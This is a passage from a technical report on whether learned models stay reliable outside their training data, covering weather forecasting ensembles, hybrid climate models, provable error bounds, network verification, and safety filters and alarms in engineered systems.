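"Far beyond" means by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in that month's highest temperature. The advantage grew at that level partly because the European ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and on those WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google, had errors 18 percent larger than the European ensemble's. Most of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from avoiding false alarms. The cold results are stronger evidence of skill on extremes, because all four learned ensembles also did better than the European ensemble when cold far beyond the record did occur.

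For wind, three of the four learned ensembles beat the European one at the record threshold, and the smallest learned model did worse. Two of those three lost their advantage in ten-day forecasts when the threshold was far beyond the record. The choice of reference data also affected the results. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, three of the learned ensembles were generally worse than the European one at the heat-record threshold, although they mostly regained their lead for more extreme heat.

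Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles on heat, using HRES-fc0 as the truth, and found that both beat the European ensemble at every lead time up to five days. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than all 50 of the European ensemble's forecasts, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the learned ensembles. Both learned ensembles started from the European Centre's analyses and were trained partly on them, which may have helped them in a comparison against HRES-fc0, so the researchers also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles still did better on records there, but they missed half of them, while the European ensemble missed 62 to 63 percent.

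A simple statistical correction, fitted to the European ensemble's past errors, cut the share of records it missed to between 9 and 16 percent. The physics-based model could therefore simulate record heat, but its forecasts near the ground were biased and varied too little. Even after the correction, it scored worse than the learned ensembles at forecasting the chance of a record three days ahead.

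Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Neither their study nor that of Van Velthoven and colleagues removed anything from the training data, so many of the local records may have resembled weather elsewhere in that data. Both studies' results are good evidence about forecasts of the next record heatwave but weaker evidence about forecasts of an event with no precedent anywhere. The FourCastNet experiment is still the closest test of that case, but it used an older deterministic model and covered only tropical cyclones.

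### Physics as a rival and as an ingredient

The learned ensembles that did so well on heat and cold do not contain the equations of motion, but a model can learn much of the physics of ordinary weather from four decades of global data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which compared forecasts of tropical cyclones from 2025. Two learned ensembles closely reproduced the link between stronger winds and lower central pressure, although nobody had built it into them. One of the two, FGN, predicted storm locations better than the European ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms the researchers could score.

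Both learned ensembles still underestimated peak winds, and the European ensemble came closer. Part of the reason may be that the learned models were trained on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. A learned model can inherit such an error even if it never has to extrapolate.

Sun and colleagues doubt that building in a physical law would by itself have helped their model with unseen storms. In a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure balances the forces that act on the rotating air:

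g × S = V²/r + f × V

Here S is the slope of a surface of constant pressure, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the storm's centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is a measure of the Earth's rotation. Both the full and retrained versions of FourCastNet produced forecasts that violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but only the retrained version failed to produce Category 5 storms.

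A weak storm can obey gradient-wind balance as well as a strong one. At 50 kilometres from the centre in the tropics, a wind of 30 m/s balances a slope of about 2 metres per kilometre in a surface of constant pressure, and a wind of 60 m/s balances a slope of nearly 8. The law ties the wind to the pressure but does not determine how strong the storm will become. A useful physical prior would also have to describe how a storm gains energy from the warm ocean.

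### NeuralGCM, a model with both

Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that contains far more physics than this one balance. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network adds the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid to resolve.

According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), developers trained the network on the difference between the solver's output and ERA5, over forecasts of six hours to five days. Unlike a correction to a formula for critical heat flux, the network's correction feeds back into the solver at every step, so its errors can build up.

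NeuralGCM's advantage on record-breaking weather is still unproven. Wessel and colleagues tested it on the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, because it does not predict the temperature near the ground. It beat the European ensemble at most thresholds, but for record heat the difference could have been due to chance. GenCast, a purely learned ensemble also trained on ERA5, had a clear advantage on near-ground temperature. Because the two results are for different variables, they do not show whether the hybrid or the learned model is better.

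*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) tested NeuralGCM on the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. Forecasts made two to six days ahead captured the very high temperatures, but the ten-day forecast missed them. In a 40-year simulation of the region, the model's highest temperatures were also slightly too low.

A warmer climate departs much further from the training data. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran NeuralGCM with the sea surface up to 4 °C warmer everywhere. Sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the study treats warming of 3 and 4 °C as out-of-distribution. The model's global average temperature and rainfall, and its main wind patterns in the lower atmosphere, changed much as they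 do in physics-based climate models. Its warming at high altitude and its winds in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, differed from those in the physics-based models.

Nobody has observed such a climate, so Chen and colleagues could compare NeuralGCM only with other models, which have errors of their own. They also held the average air pressure at the Earth's surface fixed to keep the simulation stable. Even so, the result fits NeuralGCM's design. The model uses equations of motion that still hold in a warmer world, but its network learned the effects of clouds and storms from the past climate. Rising air in tropical storms carries much of the heat to high altitudes, so the network is a plausible source of the differences there.

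## How far can physical knowledge bound a model's errors?

If engineers know the equation a system obeys, they can sometimes prove a limit on a model's error, even for inputs unlike the training data. The limit is tight for systems that settle into a steady state, such as a cooling object, but widens fast for unstable systems. It no longer applies if the equation changes. Engineers can also use physics to limit the harm from wrong predictions, for example by adding a component that overrides dangerous commands. Such components have worked well in tests where their assumptions were nearly right, but moderate errors in those assumptions have caused frequent failures.

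### Average accuracy and a proven limit

An average error describes only the cases tested, and a low average can still include huge individual errors, as it did for the Bowring hybrid model of critical heat flux.

An error bound is a proven upper limit on how wrong a prediction can be, under stated assumptions. A model with a larger average error can be the safer choice if it has such a bound. Suppose model A has an average error of 2 percent and no known maximum, while model B has an average error of 5 percent and a maximum of 10 percent. An engineer who keeps a 12 percent safety margin can rely on model B, but no margin is certain to be large enough for model A.

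### From a violated equation to an error limit

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, proved a limit of this kind for networks that approximate the solution of a known equation. Suppose the true state x of a system obeys dx/dt = f(x), and a network predicts x̂. The residual is the amount by which the prediction violates the equation:

r(t) = dx̂/dt − f(x̂)

An engineer can calculate r from the network and the equation, without knowing the true answer. The prediction is then the exact solution of a slightly different equation, one with r as an extra push. Only a wrong starting state and this push can separate the prediction from the truth, so the error obeys

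error at time t ≤ e^(ωt) × (error at the start) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(ω(t−s)) δ(s) ds

Here δ(s) is an upper bound on the size of r at time s. The growth rate ω is negative if small disturbances die out and positive if they grow. The integral adds up the violations from every moment s, each scaled by how much it grows or shrinks in the remaining time. The result holds for any network design, even on inputs not used in training.

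For example, an object might cool at a rate of 0.1 per second, so that ω = −0.1. If a network predicting its temperature starts from the correct value and never violates the cooling law by more than 0.5 K per second, earlier errors decay as new ones are added. The limit on the network's error therefore rises towards 0.5/0.1 = 5 K but never exceeds it, however long the forecast.

Suppose a reactor's power grows at 0.0686 per second, the rate for a reactivity of 0.003. The network's output violates the equation by at most 0.5 percentage points of full power per second.

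| Time | Error limit, cooling object | Error limit, reactor power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.2 K | 7 points |
| 30 s | 4.8 K | 50 points |
| 60 s | 5.0 K | 440 points |

The proof is as valid for the reactor as for the cooling object, but a limit of 50 points is useless during a startup from 1 percent of full power, because the true power would reach only about 8 percent after 30 seconds.

For systems like the reactor, Hillebrecht and Unger suggest restarting the forecast from measurements before the limit grows too large. If a sensor accurate to 1 point resets the reactor forecast every five seconds, the limit never exceeds 4.4 points. They tested a similar scheme on a pendulum balanced upside down on a cart, splitting four seconds into 50 intervals. The true error stayed below the limit throughout. Most of the limit came from the network's error at the start of each interval, and violations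 of the equation contributed less.

### Finding the growth rate

The growth rate is harder to find for nonlinear equations, so the 2022 proof uses the Lipschitz constant instead, which is the largest factor by which f can amplify a difference between two states. This constant is never negative, so the limit grows even for a system that settles down. For the equation dx/dt = −2x, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the growth rate is −2. By time 2, the Lipschitz version allows a starting error to grow 55-fold, while the actual error shrinks to 2 percent of its original size. Hillebrecht and Unger also warn that estimating the constant from too few points may give too low a value, which invalidates the limit.

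*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) bounds a model's error using a measure of how fast two nearby states can move apart, which ignores motion that only turns them together. On a system that spirals outwards, the true final error was 0.039 and the new bound was 0.060, while the Lipschitz bound was about 22.7 because it counted the rotation as growth. On another oscillating system, adding the new bound to the training loss gave a final error of 0.0006, compared with 0.0044 for ordinary training.

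Their limit on the error applies only while the true state and the prediction both stay in a region where the engineer has checked the growth rate. It can also be very loose. For 96 quantities that decay at widely different speeds, it was more than 5,000 times the true error.

Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, extended the method to equations in space and time, where errors at the edges also spread inwards. In a test on the heat equation, leaving out the edge errors made the error estimate far too low. For slow flow past a cylinder, they could not derive the error growth rate by hand, so they calculated it on finer and finer grids until it settled near 0.014. At that rate an error takes about 50 time units to double, so the error limit stays useful for a long forecast. But the guarantee then depends on a numerical estimate of the growth rate.

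### Checking every point

The proof needs a cap on the violation throughout the interval, but PINN training measures the violation only at check points. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, illustrate the problem with the equation f(x) = 0, whose solution is zero everywhere. They construct a function that equals zero at every check point and rises steeply to 1 between them. Its training error is exactly zero, but it is wrong by 1 almost everywhere. Adding check points does not help if the function can become steeper each time. They prove that if the steepness of the networks has a fixed maximum, the networks converge to the right answer as the violation shrinks to zero.

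Network verification calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. The simplest version passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and x can be anything from 0 to 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but loose, since the output actually stays between 0 and 1. If the program splits the inputs into 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 and treats each half separately, the limits tighten to 0 and 2.

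Splitting the input ranges into more regions gives tighter limits but takes more computation. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs creates 1,024 regions, and doing the same for 100 inputs creates about 10³⁰. Practical tools use better approximations, but the computation they need still grows steeply with the size of the problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues used such tools to cap how far a network's solution violated each of several equations, then converted the cap into a limit on the error. For a two-dimensional equation whose solution peaks at 0.051, the proven limit was 0.0040 and the true error was 0.0018. Capping the violation took 45 minutes. On an oscillator, the limit was about 50 times the true error in the easiest case and up to 190 times in the hardest, although the network had only two layers of 10 units. All the limits were valid, but the tight ones were for problems much simpler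 than the flow in a reactor core.

### When the equation changes

All these proofs assume the equation is correct. Suppose a fuel rod's surface heats at 10 K per second and loses heat to boiling water at a rate of 0.1 per second. Its temperature settles where heating and cooling balance, at 10/0.1 = 100 K above the water. A network with an error limit of 5 K would be accurate enough for most purposes.

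If boiling stops cooling the rod effectively and the rate drops to 0.01, the temperature rises toward 10/0.01 = 1,000 K above the water. It leaves the 5 K band in about 0.6 seconds and reaches 186 K after 10 seconds. The network still predicts 100 K, and its residual is as small as before because the engineer calculates it with the old equation. The theorem no longer applies because one of its assumptions is now false.

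The engineer could make the guarantee cover both situations by allowing any cooling rate from 0.01 to 0.1, but could then be sure only that the rod settles between 100 and 1,000 K above the water temperature.

Unknown grip has the same effect on a stopping distance. By v²/(2μg), a car braking from 25 m/s stops in 40 metres if the grip μ is 0.8 and in 319 metres if it is 0.1. The true distance lies between these figures for any grip in that range, but a planner that always allowed for the longer distance would drive on dry tarmac as if it were icy. With 100 metres of clear road, and ignoring reaction time, the car could travel at only 14 m/s (31 mph), compared with 40 m/s if the grip were known to be 0.8.

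Measuring the grip as between 0.5 and 0.8 would narrow the range to 40–64 metres. But the range of grip values also has to include the real road's grip, and ice can be more slippery than the assumed worst case.

### Capped corrections and physical limits

Engineers can build limits into a model's output without solving a differential equation. If a formula is never wrong by more than E, and a cap stops the learned correction from changing the formula's result by more than α, the corrected result is never wrong by more than E + α. The designer chooses α but must establish E separately. For critical heat flux in rod bundles, the look-up table was itself so often far wrong that even a tiny cap would not produce a useful limit.

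A designer can also forbid outputs that physics rules out. In a simple tyre model, a car cannot accelerate, brake or corner at more than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, drove a full-scale electric car on a dry test track where they had estimated μ at 0.92. One percent of the measured accelerations were above 0.99 g, so a model with a ceiling of 0.92 g would have excluded motion that the car produced. The law of friction is a good approximation, but a hard limit based on it needs a margin for the error in μ and for effects the simple model leaves out.

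### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the learned controller as it is and checks each command before the machine carries it out. Sahin and colleagues' filter uses a quantity V, defined for every state of the car. V is the car's smallest distance to the track's edge over the next 12 seconds, assuming the best possible steering and throttle and worst-case disturbances. If V is positive, the car can still stay on the track.

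When the driver or controller issues a command, the filter uses a physical model to predict the car's state a short time Δt later. It accepts the command if

V(next state) ≥ the larger of (1 − 3Δt) × V(current state) and 0

so the margin can shrink only gradually and the car may not enter a state with no way out. Otherwise the filter picks the closest acceptable command from 129 candidates. If none is acceptable, a learned recovery controller takes over. Exact calculation of V is impractical for a model with eight variables, so a neural network approximates it. The network takes the road's grip as an input.

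In simulation, the researchers paired the filter with a controller that left the track on every run without it. With the right grip value, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs at each grip level from 0.4 to 2.0, including on track shapes missing from the training data. The filter failed often when its grip value was wrong by 0.2:

| True grip | Grip given to the filter | Runs that left the track |
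|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

When the true grip was 0.92, an error of 0.3 in the grip estimate led to failure in about 90 percent of runs. Overestimating grip on a slippery surface was the worst mistake, because the filter then intervened too little. Underestimating grip also caused failures, because the filter's corrections were wrong for a car with more grip than estimated.

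In tests on the real car, a professional driver tried to leave the track, and the filter prevented it in every session, altering the driver's commands 84 percent of the time. The researchers also gave it wrong grip values, but only between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface they rated at 0.92, inside the range where the simulated filter always worked. They describe the network's V as uncertified. Their evidence for it is successful runs, and 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 percent. The filter tracks only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the edge of the track, and it does not consider rollover.

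Other filters have had similar success. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter kept a real car on an oval track when its driver misjudged a turn, and it took about 3 milliseconds to choose each command. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test on 16 obstacle layouts with models that assumed a friction of 1.0. When the real friction was 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on seven layouts and the filtered system on one. With so few layouts, that difference could be due to chance.

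This filter seems to tolerate an error of 0.3 far better than the one on the race track. Much of the gap is probably due to differences between the tests, because the obstacle planner was safe on nine of the 16 layouts without a filter, whereas the racing controller always needed one.

### Simple backup controllers

Engineers can also pair a complicated learned component with a simple one that they can analyse fully. Perception Simplex, a design for automated cars, uses a conventional algorithm to detect obstacles from lidar. Its developers worked out strict bounds on what the algorithm can and cannot detect, which nobody has managed for a large vision network. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm finds, and a collision is possible, the system takes corrective action. In simulations, this gave a guarantee against missed obstacles within the algorithm's known limits.

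A backup such as an emergency stop works only if the supervisor triggers it while the stopping distance is still shorter than the distance to the hazard, so the supervisor needs a good model of how the machine stops. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) simulated a self-balancing wheel that had to avoid a person and stay inside an arena. A design that relied on learned models of turning and stopping completed 84.0 percent of its missions safely and broke a safety limit in 7.2 percent, mostly by leaving the arena. The simulations drew the wheel's properties from the range of uncertainty that the designers had planned for, so unfamiliar conditions did not cause these violations.

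### Physics as an alarm

Where engineers cannot prove a limit on a model's error, they can use how far its prediction violates the physical equations as a warning. *NeuroForge* tests this on networks that predict air flow around wing sections. Across three types of network, cases with larger violations tended to have larger errors. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, with 0.61 for the strongest network. When a case from the worst tenth was paired with one from the rest, the worse case had the larger violation about nine times in ten.

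The alarm's performance on unfamiliar conditions varied. For a weaker network, the correlation was 0.75 when the Reynolds number (the flow's speed and size relative to its viscosity) was outside the training range. It fell to 0.31 for wing angles outside the training range, though adding a learned correction raised it to 0.75. A network trained on wings had a violation about seven times higher on a cylinder than on familiar wings. This is encouraging, but it comes from one unfamiliar shape.

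An alarm based on how far a prediction violates the flow equations misses some errors. The equations of steady, incompressible flow contain only differences in pressure, so a network could add the same amount to the pressure everywhere without changing the violation. The right answer can also show a small violation, so *NeuroForge* uses the violation to rank predictions and a separate statistical method to attach error bands. The bands contained the true pressure in about 90 percent of cases, as intended, but their guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases.

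An alarm that checks only the model's output would also miss the fuel rod's loss of cooling, because that output still satisfies the old equation. To detect the change, engineers have to check the physics against measurements. *PIA* (2026) describes an alarm that does this for plants with pumps, tanks and valves. A language model receives a description of the plant, proposes relations that should hold between the sensor readings, and tests them on records of normal operation. The finished detector is a fixed set of formulas that engineers can read.

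If 10 litres per second flow into a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres and 8 flow out, the water should rise by 1 millimetre per second. If the level stays still, there is a leak, a faulty sensor or a stuck valve. During design, the system reports each relation's false alarm rate and lists the sensors that no relation covers, so engineers know where the alarm cannot detect faults.

Error bounds make comparisons between predictions and measurements more informative. If the predicted fuel rod temperature is accurate to within 5 K and the thermometer to within 2 K, a gap of more than 7 K means that at least one of the assumptions behind these bounds is false. After the cooling fails, the gap would exceed 7 K in about 0.8 seconds, provided that the thermometer responds that quickly.

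### What the guarantees assume

Each method depends on sensors and on a physical model, in different ways.

| Method | Assumption about sensors | Assumption about the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound | The error in the starting state has a known maximum | The equation still holds, and the growth rate is not too low |
| Capped correction | The inputs to the formula are accurate | The formula's own error has a known maximum |
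| Limit on outputs | Any measured quantity in the limit, such as grip, is accurate | The real machine cannot exceed the limit |
| Safety filter | Position, speed, grip and hazards are accurate | The model predicts the effect of the next command |
| Backup controller | The supervisor can tell when to take over | The backup can still make the system safe at that point |
| Network verification | The real inputs lie in the region that engineers checked | The property they proved is the one that matters for safety |
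| Alarm on the model's output | The inputs are accurate | The equation still holds |
| Alarm on measurements | Faults do not cancel out across the sensors that it compares | The relation holds whenever the plant is healthy |

Critics doubt that these assumptions will hold in open environments. The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models in scale, since researchers test them on small networks and images. It added that real changes, such as in the weather, often have no simple mathematical description, so engineers cannot define which inputs to check. And a model designed to be safe under every possible shift may be so conservative that it performs poorly, like a planner that treats every road as icy.

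Supporters of filters and backups reply that they need to verify only a small component that limits what the large network can do, not the network itself. This is a good answer for hazards that a simple component can detect, such as a solid object ahead, but it does not help with a closed, empty freeway.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, answers the objection about undefined conditions by narrowing the task. His example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. It has to be right only when the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of its direction, and it must reject anything else. But position and direction are what the network estimates, so it has to recognise from the image alone that they are out of range, which is again the problem of detecting unfamiliar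 inputs, with the same limits. Valentin also accepts that some conditions, such as unusual lighting or objects, cannot be fully listed in advance.

The usual response to the criticism that robust methods are too cautious is to adapt them during operation. The committee itself recommends research that combines robust methods with real-time adjustment. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, present a vehicle filter that estimates uncertainty from the car's responses and widens or narrows its safety margin to match. Their guarantee limits the probability of a violation at each step, so the expected number of violations it allows grows with the length of the drive. If the chance of a violation were 0.1 percent per step and the filter ran 20 times a second, a ten-minute drive would have 12,000 steps, and the guarantee would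 allow about 12 violations on average.

A filter can allow for small errors in its grip estimate without slowing the car much. A version of the filter by Sahin and colleagues that allowed for grip 10 percent above or below its estimate was only 3 percent slower on unfamiliar tracks, with no failures. Allowing for everything from ice to dry tarmac would slow the car far more, so the filter needs a current estimate of the grip. Gentle driving gives little information about grip, so a car that suddenly meets ice may not get a good measurement until no command can keep it on the road.
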